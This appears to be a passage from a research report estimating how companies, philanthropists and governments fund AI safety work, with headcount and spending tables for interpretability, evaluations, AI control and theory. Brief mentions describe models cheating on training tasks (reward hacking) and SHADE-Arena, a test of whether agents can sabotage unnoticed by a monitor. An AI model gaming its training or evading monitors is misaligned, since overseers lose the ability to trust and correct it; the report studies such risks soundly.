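Anthropic's work on its training tasks that spring is harder to classify. In April it stopped changing these tasks for about a month while it rebuilt the system for running and checking them. It flagged more than 10% of the tasks, including some that a model could cheat on and others that were broken. Fixing a broken task improves the product, while removing chances to cheat may also prevent dangerous behaviour. The experiment with the 80 tasks clearly counts as alignment research, since its purpose was to find out how cheating in training affects a model's behaviour. The repairs should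 be counted under post-training unless Anthropic discloses how much of the work its alignment researchers did.

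## Combining the sources: interpretability as a worked example

Interpretability is a good area for trying out the four kinds of record together. Foundations, AI companies and venture investors have all funded it, and it is easier to distinguish from ordinary product work than training on human feedback is. Its funding can be estimated by counting people, correcting the count, converting it into dollars, and checking the result against grants, financing rounds and papers.

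### What interpretability researchers do

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through many layers of arithmetic. Training determines the details of that arithmetic, so even developers do not know what most of the numbers stand for. Interpretability researchers try to find out, and the most ambitious want something like a circuit diagram of the whole model. According to *Reverse engineering*, an entry in *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), such a diagram would let people predict how a model will act in new situations and change its goals safely.

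One obstacle is that a single number often responds to several unrelated concepts. Sparse coding is an attempt to separate them. Researchers write a model's activations x as a sum of many possible features:

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each d is a fixed pattern of activations, and each f is the strength of that pattern in a given text. The researchers train a second network to find patterns that add up to something close to x while keeping nearly all the f values at zero. If this works, each of the few patterns with a nonzero f stands for something a person can recognise, such as a place name or an insult.

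Other researchers aim for less than a full explanation. Some build detectors that check a model's activations for signs that it is lying, and some add a pattern to the activations to change its behaviour. All of these methods require access to a model's internals. Outsiders have that access for openly released models but not for most of the leading companies' models, which gives the companies' staff an advantage.

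The boundary of interpretability is unclear. *White-box safety (i.e. Interpretability)*, the 2025 review's page on the area, divides it into 14 lines of work and notes that the section "isn't very conceptually clean". One line of work traces a model's behaviour back to its training data, and another, steering, changes a model more than it explains it. A narrow definition would exclude both.

### When each kind of money arrived

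Companies began funding interpretability research early. Chris Olah, whose name appears in all three yearly editions of the shallow review, studied image-recognition models at Google in the 2010s and later worked at OpenAI. In 2021 he co-founded Anthropic, whose investors have paid for interpretability research since. Conjecture, a smaller start-up, launched with venture money in April 2022.

Most of the grants that name interpretability came later. The Long-Term Future Fund funded the founder of Leap Labs in April 2023, and Timaeus had received $145,000 through Manifund by the end of that year. Goodfire announced its first venture round in August 2024.

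These are the latest possible dates, because an earlier general-support grant could have paid for interpretability without naming it. Even so, companies were involved from early on and grants and venture money came in alongside theirs, which does not look like foundations building up the area and companies then taking it over.

### A first count of people

In McAleese's *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025), ten organisations with 122 FTEs carry the interpretability label.

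| Organisation | Founded | FTEs | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2021 | 40 | Investors and customers |
| Goodfire | 2024 | 29 | Venture investors |
| Tilde | 2024 | 5 | Start-up |
| Guide Labs | 2024 | 4 | Start-up |
| Transluce | 2024 | 15 | Foundations and individual donors |
| David Bau's group | 2022 | 12 | University and research grants |
| Timaeus | 2023 | 8 | Grants |
| Max Tegmark's group | 2022 | 5 | University and research grants |
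| Simplex | 2024 | 2 | Grants |
| Decode Research | 2024 | 2 | Grants |

The four companies have 78 of the 122, or 64%. An estimator should check each organisation's legal form before relying on that figure, because McAleese's categories describe research topics, not funders. Anthropic is a company, and *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* includes Goodfire in its short list of for-profit alignment companies. Tilde and Guide Labs are much smaller, so a mistake about either would not matter much. If both ran on grants, the corporate share would fall to 57%.

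Transluce accounts for a third of the non-company staff, so its funding needs a closer look. The 2024 review lists Transluce's funders as Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures, John Schulman and Wojciech Zaremba. Schulman and Zaremba are co-founders of OpenAI, so some of this money may come from AI wealth. Under the legal-form rule it still counts as philanthropic, with a note on the separate line for such gifts. Foundations and governments may both fund the university groups, but the split between them doesn't affect the corporate share.

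### Correcting the labels

A bigger problem is that McAleese puts each organisation in one category, although some of Anthropic's 40 people work on areas other than interpretability. The 2024 review lists Anthropic researchers under red-teaming, deception monitoring and the supervision of stronger models. Interpretability also made up only 24% of the safety papers that Delaney and colleagues collected from three AI companies, so the safety researchers at one of them probably don't all work on it.

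McAleese makes the opposite error with Google DeepMind. He files all 30 people he counts there under miscellaneous research, so the company adds nobody to his interpretability count. Yet he has named DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team as an example of the teams he counts, so its members are in his total but in the wrong area.

Papers can show roughly how many people are missing. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) covers work that applies simple interpretability tools to practical safety problems. One of its three listed outputs has eight authors, and the 2025 review names five of them, including Neel Nanda and Arthur Conmy, in its entry for Google DeepMind, so five is a reasonable minimum for the company's interpretability researchers. OpenAI has at least one well-known interpretability researcher, Leo Gao, but McAleese lists its 15 people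 under language-model safety.

The interpretability category is missing some non-company staff too. McAleese also lists EleutherAI under language-model safety, although the 2024 review describes the group's interpretability tools and counts six people working on them. McAleese lists FAR.AI under miscellaneous research, although the same review says it produces many interpretability papers.

The next table shows one way to correct the count. Its new figures are illustrative guesses, and a serious estimate would replace them with names.

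| Employer | McAleese's label | Corrected count | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 40 | 25 | Some safety staff work on other areas |
| Google DeepMind | 0 | 10 | At least five named researchers |
| OpenAI | 0 | 4 | Small number of named researchers |
| Goodfire, Tilde and Guide Labs | 38 | 31 | Some of Goodfire's work is biology |
| Transluce, Timaeus, Simplex and Decode | 27 | 27 | None |
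| Bau and Tegmark groups | 17 | 17 | None |
| EleutherAI and part of FAR.AI | 0 | 11 | Filed under other categories |

Companies now account for 70 of the 125 people, which lowers their share from 64% to 56%. The total has barely changed because the errors were in opposite directions, so comparing only the totals would not have revealed them.

People who change employers can also end up in the wrong row. The 2024 review listed Lee Sharkey and Lucius Bushnaq under Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and had a grant-funded interpretability programme. The 2025 review lists them under reverse engineering, in an entry that gives no employers, so whether grants still pay their salaries would have to be checked elsewhere.

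### From people to dollars

If a researcher's full cost is $800,000 a year at a company (twice a $400,000 salary) and $300,000 elsewhere, companies spend $56 million on interpretability in 2025 and everyone else spends $16.5 million. Companies then account for 77% of the spending, compared with 56% of the researchers. Including this difference in cost changes the corporate share more than all the label corrections did.

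Financing records provide a check on the company figure. If Goodfire spends each announced round over 30 months, its spending in 2025 comes to $17 million, or about $590,000 for each of the 29 people McAleese counts. If it spends each round over 18 months, the total is $28 million, or $970,000 per person. The assumed cost of $800,000 per person lies between these estimates, so neither period is ruled out. A lower cost seems more likely for a young start-up that does not train the largest models, which favours the longer period. But Goodfire was growing, and if it averaged only 20 people over the year, even the longer period implies $850,000 per person.

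Grant records are a weaker check because they are so incomplete. The 2024 review lists publicly announced funding over 2023 and 2024 for five interpretability groups or projects.

| Group or project | Announced funding, 2023 and 2024 | Estimated staff |
|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI | $2,642,273 | 6 |
| Causal abstraction | $737,000 | 1 to 10 |
| Timaeus | $700,050 | 10 or more |
| Leap Labs | $425,000 | 1 to 10 |
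| Simplex | $74,000 | 1 to 10 |

The total is about $4.6 million, or $2.3 million a year, far below the $16.5 million estimated from headcount for 2025. Growth explains some of the gap, but most of it probably comes from money missing from the review, which gives no amount for Transluce and only "millions" for its two largest entries. The Timaeus figures confirm that announced funding is incomplete, since $700,050 over two years would give ten people $35,000 a year each, with nothing left for computing. An estimator should therefore use headcount for the philanthropic side as well, and use grants to identify the funders.

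A group's funders need checking every year because they can change, as EleutherAI's did. In 2023 Gavin named five companies and an investor as its funders. The 2024 list dropped Canva and Nat Friedman and added Open Philanthropy, Mozilla and the Omidyar Network. On this evidence, the group's funding moved away from companies. The 2024 review also lists "some fraction" of EleutherAI's $2.6 million under research on detecting unusual behaviour in models, which creates the same risk of double counting as Redwood's budget did in 2023.

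### Carrying the ranges through

None of these inputs is precise, so the 77% needs a range. Combining all the lowest guesses for one end and all the highest for the other would exaggerate the uncertainty. For example, *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (McAleese, 2022) gives an estimate of 277 technical researchers, with a range of 99 to 558. Those limits are the sums of the lower and upper bounds in its 22 rows, so the true total could reach them only if the estimates were too high in every row or too low in every row.

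If the errors in different rows are independent, some of them cancel. The estimator squares the distance between each row's estimate and its bound, adds the squares and takes the square root. For McAleese's table, this gives about 203 to 374. The right width for the range is probably between the widths the two methods give, because he used one definition of AI safety throughout, and an error in that definition would shift many rows in the same direction.

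For a share, it is easier to work with the ratio of corporate to other spending, C/(P + G). The estimate of $56 million against $16.5 million is a ratio of 3.4. Four guesses went into it: the number of company researchers, their cost, the number of other researchers, and their cost. If guess *i* could be wrong by a factor fᵢ in either direction, and the errors are independent, the ratio could be wrong by a factor of

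F = exp(√((ln f₁)² + (ln f₂)² + (ln f₃)² + (ln f₄)²))

Suppose each guess could be too high or too low by a factor of 1.5. A company researcher, for instance, might cost between about $530,000 and $1.2 million. Then F is 2.25, and the ratio is between 1.5 and 7.6. A ratio r corresponds to a share of r / (1 + r), so the corporate share is between 60% and 88%. Taking every guess at its extreme instead would give a range of 40% to about 94%.

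On these assumptions, companies and their investors probably paid for most interpretability research in 2025. This conclusion depends on company researchers costing more than others. If everyone cost the same, the two counts would give a corporate share of 42% to 69%, which could be a minority or a majority.

Errors that repeat from year to year distort a trend less than a level. If the estimated cost of company researchers is a third too high in both 2025 and 2026, the corporate share will be too high in both years, but a rise between them will still show up as a rise. A simulation that draws random values for all the inputs thousands of times should draw this cost once per run and apply it to both years. Drawing it separately for each year would create changes that never happened and make the trend look more uncertain than it is.

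The financing records suggest how the corporate share might change in 2026. If Goodfire spends its funding rounds over 30 months, its spending would rise by about $60 million that year. If half of the increase goes to alignment research and other companies' spending does not change, corporate spending would rise from $56 million to $86 million. Other funders would then have to increase their spending from $16.5 million to about $25 million to keep the corporate share at 77%. This is possible because Coefficient Giving expected its commitments for technical AI safety and related work to almost triple in 2026, but its totals do not show how much is for interpretability.

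### The apparent fall since 2022

McAleese's dataset also suggests that interpretability has become slightly less corporate, but this trend is unreliable. Of the ten interpretability organisations, only Anthropic and the two university groups existed by the end of 2022. Anthropic accounts for 40 of their combined headcount of 57, so the corporate share in 2022 seems to be 70%. It then falls to 62% in 2023, when Timaeus appears, and is 64% in 2024 and 2025.

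The fall comes from backdating, since McAleese's model also uses Anthropic's 2025 headcount of 40 for 2022. He acknowledged the problem when a reader who remembered the field in 2015 guessed that it had at most 30 people then, whereas the model has about 50. Another reader pointed out that McAleese's estimate for 2016 had risen from below 50 researchers in his 2022 post to more than 100. He attributed the difference partly to the new model and partly to organisations he had added.

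The 2022 post is more useful for that year because McAleese made its estimates at the time. It puts Anthropic at 15 people, with a 95% range of 5 to 40 and low confidence. The backdated figure is at the top of that range. The table shows how the 2022 share changes with the treatment of each group.

| Treatment of 2022 | Company people | Other people | Corporate share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 headcounts for everyone | 40 | 17 | 70% |
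| Steady growth from one person at founding to the 2025 headcount | 11 | 2 | 84% |
| Anthropic's 2022 estimate, 2025 headcounts for the universities | 15 | 17 | 47% |
| Anthropic's 2022 estimate, universities at half their 2025 size | 15 | 8.5 | 64% |
| The same, with ten people at Conjecture | 25 | 8.5 | 75% |

Assuming steady growth instead of flat headcounts makes the fall steeper, because Anthropic started a year before the university groups. Correcting only Anthropic's headcount turns the fall into a 17-point rise. If the university groups were half their present size, the share did not change.

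The last row is included because the dataset applies later labels, as well as later headcounts, to earlier years. Conjecture worked on interpretability for most of 2022, but McAleese categorized it as miscellaneous research in 2025, so it is missing from the interpretability data for every year. He estimated that Conjecture had ten researchers in 2022. Anthropic's 15 still include people who work on other areas, and DeepMind is still missing.

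The headcounts give results from 47% to 84%, too wide a range to establish whether the corporate share of interpretability rose or fell between 2022 and 2025. Settling this would require rebuilding the 2022 staff lists from archived team pages, papers and employment histories. That is practical because the area is small, with perhaps 100 people to trace.

### The shallow reviews and their changing categories

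The three shallow reviews are the only other source with yearly staff estimates by research area. Each entry covers a line of research and typically gives its aims, some of the people involved, an estimate of how many people work on it, recent papers and funders. The reviewers worked from public information, and in 2024 they spent about an hour on each entry. Many staff figures are therefore wide ranges such as "10-50".

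Adding up the interpretability entries gives implausibly fast growth. In 2023 the entries with a staff figure came to about 123 people, excluding volunteers. In 2025 the 14 entries came to between 384 and 934. *Methodology*, the 2025 review's account of how its team worked, puts the growth of the field at around 20% a year. At that rate, 123 people would have become about 177 by 2025.

Much of the excess is double counting. The 2025 reviewers allowed people and papers to appear under several headings, and Lee Sharkey appears under both reverse engineering and pragmatic interpretability. The pragmatic entry also names Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the philosopher David Chalmers, who probably do not work on it full time. The reviewers also searched harder. The review had about 800 links in 2025, compared with 300 in 2024 and 200 in 2023.

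The categories changed at the same time. Until 2024 the main division was between understanding models and controlling them, and several entries each covered a single group, such as Timaeus or Simplex. In 2025 the reviewers divided research by whether it involves looking inside the model, and they named entries after methods. The table shows where some of the work appears in each of the three editions.

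| Kind of work | Staff in 2023 | Staff in 2024 | Staff in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse engineering | 80 | 100 or more | 100 to 200 |
| Sparse coding | No separate entry | 10 to 50 | 50 to 100 |
| Causal abstraction | No figure | 1 to 10 | 10 to 30 |
| How structure forms in training | 10 | 10 or more | 10 to 50 |
| Steering through activations | 15, and 20 under control | 10 or more, under control | 20 to 100 |
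| Pragmatic interpretability | No entry | No entry | 30 to 60 |

Sparse coding is the safest row to compare over time, because its one-sentence definition is the same in 2024 and 2025. Steering is one of the riskiest, because Gavin listed it twice in 2023, only under control in the next edition, and under interpretability in 2025. Adding up each year's interpretability section would make steering researchers appear to leave the area and come back, even though they kept doing the same work.

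The simplest way to handle new categories is to merge them until the old and new versions cover the same ground. If steering counts as interpretability in every year, it no longer matters where the reviewers put it. This works when whole entries move. When an old entry splits, the estimator needs weights. Let N(i) be the number of people in old category *i*, and w(i, j) the fraction of them whose work belongs in new category *j*. The number in the new category is then

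N′(j) = Σ w(i, j) × N(i), summed over the old categories

The weights can come from sorting a sample of the old entry's papers under the new headings. Lie detection, for example, was under the prevention of deception in the 2024 review and became part of interpretability in 2025. If the old entry covered ten people, and 12 of 20 sampled papers looked inside the model, about six people would carry over to interpretability. With only 20 papers, the 95% range for the fraction is 36% to 81%, which gives about four to eight people. The calculation then includes that range along with the others.

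A quicker method is to count one year under both schemes and scale the earlier years by the ratio of the new count to the old. The estimator should calculate separate ratios for companies and for everyone else. Suppose the 2024 count is 60 company researchers and 40 others under the old scheme, and 90 and 50 under the new one. The ratios are then 1.5 and 1.25. An earlier year with 30 people in each group becomes 45 and 37.5, which raises the corporate share from 50% to about 55%. A single ratio would have left it at 50%. The two ratios can differ because a new category may draw mainly on one kind of employer. For instance, at least two of the three outputs under pragmatic interpretability come largely from Google DeepMind or Anthropic researchers.

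Funding amounts cannot be carried forward in the same way, because the 2025 reviewers still named funders but stopped collecting public funding figures. A dollar series based on the shallow reviews therefore ends with the money announced for 2023 and 2024. Extending it requires either going back to the funders' own records or converting headcounts into dollars and marking the break in the series.

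### Changes within areas and changes in their size

Once every area has a corporate share, an analyst can explain why the field-wide share changed. The field-wide share is the average of the areas' shares, weighted by their spending, so it can rise because companies pay for more of the work within each area, or because areas that were already mostly corporate grow faster than the others.

Let W(a) be area *a*'s fraction of all spending in the field and S(a) its corporate share. Between two years, the field-wide share changes by

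ΔS = Σ W̄(a) × ΔS(a) + Σ S̄(a) × ΔW(a)

where Δ is the change between the years and a bar means the average of the two. The first sum is the change within areas, and the second is the effect of their changing sizes. Together they account for the whole change, with nothing left over.

Suppose a field has two areas, and companies fund 80% of the first and 10% of the second in both years. If the first area grows from 20% to 60% of all spending, the field-wide corporate share rises from 24% to 52%. Neither area's corporate share has changed, so the first sum is zero and the second is the full 28 points. A report that the field had shifted to corporate funding would be accurate, but a grant-maker would be wrong to conclude that companies were taking over the second area, because foundations and governments still fund 90% of it.

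Often both changes happen together. If the first area's share had also risen, from 60% to 80%, the field-wide share would have gone from 20% to 52%. Of that 32-point increase, 8 points would come from the rise in the first area's share and 24 from the area's growth.

The same formula works inside an area, with organisations in place of areas. In McAleese's data, each interpretability organisation is either fully corporate or not corporate at all, and none of them switches. The apparent fall in the corporate share from 70% to 64% is therefore due entirely to changes in the organisations' relative sizes. The seven organisations that started after 2022 have 65 people, 38 of them (58%) at companies. Adding this group to one that is 70% corporate lowers the overall share, even though the number of company researchers nearly doubles.

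Labels affect how the formula splits a change, even when they don't affect the field-wide share. Relabelling 15 of Anthropic's staff from interpretability to other areas makes interpretability smaller and less corporate, and the other areas larger and more corporate, without changing any organisation's funding. If an estimator corrects the labels for 2025 but not for 2022, the correction alone will produce apparent changes within several areas.

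## What the records show for evaluations, AI control and theoretical research

Staff lists allowed a rough dollar estimate for interpretability. The records for evaluations, AI control and theoretical research are thinner, so the best evidence comes from tracing who has funded a handful of organisations. This usually shows when each kind of funder started paying, but seldom how much it spent in a year. Government money also matters much more in these three areas than in interpretability.

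### Evaluations

Evaluation researchers test what a model can do and how it tends to behave, mainly to learn whether it could cause serious harm. Philanthropists were the first to pay for METR, one of the best-known independent groups, a non-profit that measures how well AI agents work by themselves. METR began as a team inside the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which also does mathematical research on alignment. In November 2022 Open Philanthropy gave ARC $1.25 million over two years, according to Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Center — General Support (November 2022)*. Because this was general support, an estimator could count the $625,000 a year as funding for either evaluations or theory.

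*New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), published by METR that October, announced METR's first large institutional award. The Audacious Project is a funding initiative housed at the conference organisation TED. It lists the grantee as a collaboration between METR and RAND, a non-profit policy research institute whose own evaluations of AI systems focus mainly on misuse, so an estimator has to split the award between the two. METR also thanks the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. None of these donors are named in McAleese's table for 2024, so a total built from the usual AI safety funders would miss much of METR's money.

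METR takes no payment from AI companies, but they give it free use of their models, which it calls "significant free tokens". Suppose METR spent $20 million in a year and also used tokens with a list price of $5 million. At list price, the companies would have contributed 20% of its total resources. If the tokens cost the companies only 15% of list price, in line with Tom's Hardware's estimate for Anthropic, their contribution would be $750,000, or about 4%. The lower figure is the right one for the corporate share.

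METR has also become stricter about gifts from people who work at AI companies. Barnes wrote in an earlier fundraising post, *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, that METR would accept such gifts, except from senior decision-makers, as long as they made up less than half of its funding. It now refuses any donation made by, or at the direction of, employees of leading AI companies. If Anthropic's staff donate large sums after the company goes public, METR cannot accept any of that money while the donors still work there.

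#### Governments as payers

Governments fund evaluations in several ways, probably most of all through the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which opened in 2023 and does its own research. According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, the institute has recruited more than 100 technical staff. At an illustrative $300,000 each, 100 people would cost $30 million a year, though some of them work on other subjects. AISI also funds METR, which has a small contract to advise the European Union's AI Office on testing for loss of control. Treating all of METR's spending as philanthropic would miss both payments.

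METR also belongs to a consortium run by a US government agency, but membership is not evidence that the agency funds it. The share of METR's funding that comes from governments can't be calculated without the amounts of the AISI money and the European contract.

#### Apollo Research's change of legal form

Apollo Research is the clearest case of an evaluator moving towards private money. It was founded in May 2023 with funding from Open Philanthropy and others, according to Luthien, another safety group that is changing its legal form. Apollo Research (2026) announced in January that it was leaving its fiscal sponsor, the charity that had legally hosted it, to become a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. One reason it gave was growing market demand, which it expected to struggle to meet as a non-profit.

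Apollo raised a seed round led by the venture firm 50Y to build its products, starting with tools for monitoring AI coding agents. Philanthropists will still pay for part of its research and governance work, so classifying Apollo by its legal form would exaggerate the shift to corporate funding. Suppose Apollo spends $6 million on research in a year, with $4 million from foundations and $2 million in fees from AI companies, and another $5 million of investors' money on products. AI companies would have paid for 33% of the research, but classifying Apollo by its legal form would count 100% of it as corporate-funded.

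The real split is unknown because Apollo's announcement gives neither the size of the round nor its income from fees. Unusually, according to the announcement, the new company also paid the old non-profit for intellectual property, at a price set by an outside valuer. The non-profit intends to spend its remaining funds on its mission, perhaps on building up the evaluations field. The purchase itself funds no new research. If the non-profit later spends the proceeds on research, that spending counts as philanthropic under the legal-form rule, even if the money originally came from investors.

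#### The companies' own teams

The companies' own spending is the least visible part. Delaney and colleagues found nine company papers on safety evaluations up to July 2024, but companies report many of their tests only in system cards. There is indirect evidence that they now do more testing. METR developed a prototype for safety policies in which a company adds safeguards as its models reach measured levels of capability, and many developers have since adopted policies based on this idea. These policies require companies to keep measuring their models, so philanthropically funded research probably led companies to spend more of their own money on testing.

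How much evaluation work counts as alignment research depends on the definition. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists 13 papers on models' ability to act autonomously, six on weapons of mass destruction, three on self-replication and another 57 under red-teaming. Companies have ordinary product reasons to red-team their models, so including red-teaming would probably raise the corporate share.

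Philanthropists kept funding evaluations after governments and companies began to, and funding from all three seems to have grown. Evaluations and benchmarks received most of Open Philanthropy's technical grants in the 2024 analysis, and METR's donors became more varied. Apollo moved partly to private funding, but it is only one organisation. Total funding has fairly clearly grown, but it is uncertain whether the corporate share rose or fell, because that depends on the companies' internal budgets.

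Part of the growth may also come from higher pay rather than more researchers. Barnes wrote that METR has to compete with AI companies for staff, and that because their pay was rising rapidly, fundraising limited METR's recruitment.

### AI control

AI control researchers look for ways to limit the harm a misaligned model could do. Open Philanthropy funded the early work at Redwood Research. After a grant in 2021, it gave Redwood $10.7 million over 18 months, or about $7.1 million a year. Longterm Wiki's *Redwood Research — General Support (2023)* (2026) records a further $5.3 million in June 2023. Gavin reported the same amount as Redwood's whole budget for the previous year, so he may have mistaken one award for a year's spending.

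These grants are an upper limit on early philanthropic spending on control at Redwood, because some paid for work that came before its control research. Coefficient Giving's recent commitment of more than $70 million over two years averages more than $35 million a year, about five times the rate of the 18-month grant.

Press reports can make Redwood's new award look like two separate awards. Stan wrote in September 2026 that Redwood runs on a $36 million grant, about half of the two-year commitment. Similarly, Epoch AI's *Our funding* lists $22.7 million from Coefficient in October 2026, almost exactly a third of the $68 million that Coefficient described as covering three years. In both cases the smaller figure is probably one year's instalment, so adding it to the total commitment would count the same money twice.

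#### Company involvement since July 2024

Delaney and colleagues found no control papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI up to July 2024. They described control as a young approach that academics and civil society were exploring. By June 2025, Anthropic's website carried *SHADE-Arena* (Kutasov, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a test of whether AI agents can carry out sabotage without a monitor noticing. Its authors included people from Anthropic, the data company Scale AI and Redwood. Delaney and colleagues counted any relevant paper on a company's website, so their rule would include this one.

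Government researchers had started publishing on control too. *A sketch of an AI control safety case* (Korbak, Clymer and colleagues, 2025) has five authors, three from AISI and two from Redwood. Under fractional counting, it is 60% government and 40% non-profit.

These two papers show that companies and a government had entered the area, but they can't show what share of the work is corporate. Since few control papers appear at conferences, a proper count would require collecting preprints and blog posts from 2025 and 2026 and checking every author's employer.

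The available evidence for 2026 is about employers and products. Apollo's first products are for observing and controlling AI coding agents, so some of its investors' money now goes to control, although much of it will pay for product engineering. METR has begun studying whether developers could detect and contain an agent's unintended actions. Its staff page lists Ryan Greenblatt, who led Redwood's first control paper. Counting all of METR's work as evaluations would miss any control research he does there.

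The size of Redwood's new award makes it harder to conclude that companies have taken over the funding of AI control research. If Redwood spends $35 million a year on control and a company researcher costs $1 million a year, companies would need 35 full-time control researchers to match Redwood alone. They may have that many, especially if the count includes staff who build monitoring systems for the companies' own agents. But the count would then depend on how monitoring research is distinguished from ordinary product security.

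OpenAI brought in Redwood after the Hugging Face attack, which raises a similar question about who paid. That part of Redwood's work was corporate if OpenAI paid a fee, but if Redwood used its grant, philanthropists paid to investigate a company's accident. The corporate share of AI control work has probably risen from a very low level since mid-2024, but a few papers, one startup and one large grant are too little evidence to estimate a percentage.

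### Theoretical research

Theoretical researchers look for principled reasons why a trained system would or would not do what its developers intend. One branch, agent foundations, studies basic questions about goals, reasoning and choice, such as how a system should reason about a world that contains the system itself. Donors paid for much of this work through the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

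MIRI's funding is a poor measure of funding for theory because its priorities have changed several times. MIRI says it began focusing on agent foundations in 2013. Between 2017 and 2020 it turned mainly to alignment research that required more engineering. It then ranked policy and communications above research (MIRI, 2024). MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) explained that the organization had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and more hopeful that governments might agree to stop the development of the most advanced AI.

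The agent foundations team left MIRI at the end of June 2024. According to a newsletter from that month (MIRI, 2024), MIRI considered hosting the team as an independent group with its own restricted funding, but decided to part ways. Lack of money does not seem to have been the main reason, since MIRI still had about two years of reserves at the end of 2024, so the cut differs from a funder's withdrawal. Donors could have kept giving MIRI the same amount while its spending on theory fell, and anyone who counted every grant to MIRI as theory funding would have missed the change.

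The evidence on what happened to the researchers afterwards is mostly anecdotal. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Demski (2024) wrote in August that he had been out of work for a little over a month and had not yet secured funding. The Agent Foundations Field Network applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) on behalf of several former MIRI researchers, but someone involved commented under the newsletter that it received relatively little. The $79,000 grant in SFF's records is consistent with this.

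Mowshowitz (2025), in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, wrote that many of the good applications he saw as an SFF recommender came from groups growing beyond what the fund could support. He gave mathematics, decision theory and agent foundations their own section in his list of places to donate. This suggests the area still depended on philanthropy in 2025, but does not show how much philanthropists spent.

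#### The Alignment Project

Government became a large funder in July 2025, when UK AISI launched the Alignment Project, a fund for outside research that started with more than £15 million. By February 2026 new partners had raised the total to £27 million, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The fund received more than 800 applications, shortlisted 101 and chose 60. Its subjects include computational complexity, game theory and learning theory, though it also covers work outside theory. One grant, to economists at Yale, MIT and elsewhere, supports work on "alignment and control", so an estimator could place it in either of two areas.

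A government institute runs the fund, but not all of the money is public. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* lists as contributors public bodies, philanthropic funders, investors and four companies: OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, or 21% of the total, so companies contributed at least 21%. The announcements do not break down the other contributions, and some may be free computing, which the project also offers to its grantees.

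OpenAI's contribution could appear in records for all three sectors. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, OpenAI gives the amount as $7.5 million and explains that Renaissance Philanthropy, a non-profit, helps administer it. The money supports projects that a government institute selected. It belongs in the corporate term because a company paid it. OpenAI says it did not influence the selection, which affects the research's independence but not who paid for it.

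The UK government's call for applications, *The Alignment Project*, invites academic institutions and non-profits, so counts of company staff and papers will mostly miss this company money. OpenAI says one reason it funds outsiders is that companies have no particular advantage in many kinds of inquiry, including some conceptual and theoretical work. Corporate money may therefore reach theoretical research through grants before companies build large theory teams.

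Delaney and colleagues partly support this view. They found only two company papers on safety by design, which includes attempts to prove that a system will behave in certain ways, and they expected the approach to progress slowly without outside funding. But safety by design covers only part of theoretical research.

#### From government back to philanthropy

The government's role looks less secure than it did in February 2026, when AISI promised a second round for that summer. According to the project's website, a similar programme in 2026 is now unlikely, though AISI expects to run other academic grant programmes. The first 60 projects will still have grant money to spend.

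Some of the people behind the fund have since left government. Members of AISI's alignment team and the interpretability group Timaeus founded Resolution, which aims to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. The founders include Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist. They considered joining an AI company but wanted to be free to say so loudly if they found that alignment was difficult, and to avoid being drawn into the companies' mostly empirical research.

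The government's Alignment Project is worth £27 million, or about $36 million at the exchange rate implied by OpenAI's gift. Resolution's new base grant from Coefficient Giving is three times that, and Resolution expects Coefficient to be its only funder at first. Philanthropy will probably be the largest identifiable funder of theory once this spending is well under way.

Some of the growth will come from reclassifying existing staff. McAleese counted Timaeus's eight staff under interpretability in 2025. If they do the same work at Resolution and an estimator counts the whole organisation as theory, those eight people will move from the interpretability total to the theory total. The former AISI staff move from government to philanthropic funding. If they cost the same as before, philanthropic spending rises by as much as government spending falls, and the corporate share stays the same.

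The return to philanthropy also leaves theory dependent on very few donors. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Moskovitz and Tallinn are both heavily exposed to AI investments. Companies have fewer commercial reasons to fund theory than to fund evaluations, so theory could lose more funding than the other areas if those donors' wealth fell.

### The three areas compared

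The table covers the direction of change in each area. None of the areas has complete enough records for a yearly corporate share.

| | Evaluations | AI control | Theoretical research |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it studies | What models can do and how they tend to behave | Ways to limit harm from models that may be misaligned | Principled reasons to expect systems to behave as intended |
| Who paid first | Philanthropists for METR and Apollo; companies for their own tests | Open Philanthropy, through Redwood | Donors, largely through MIRI |
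| Who pays now | Philanthropists, governments, companies and investors | Mainly Coefficient Giving among known payers, with some government and company work | Coefficient Giving, other donors, governments and some companies |
| Main records | Funding and legal-form statements from METR and Apollo Research; AISI staffing | Grants to Redwood; Delaney and colleagues to July 2024; a few later papers | Statements from MIRI and Resolution; Alignment Project announcements |
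| Direction of change | Growth from every kind of payer | Strong philanthropic growth; companies and government have entered | Government arrived in 2025; philanthropy grew much larger in 2026 |
| Confidence | Fairly high for overall growth, low for the corporate share | High for philanthropic growth, moderate for company entry, low for the corporate share | High for the two large funding programmes, low for small grants to individuals |
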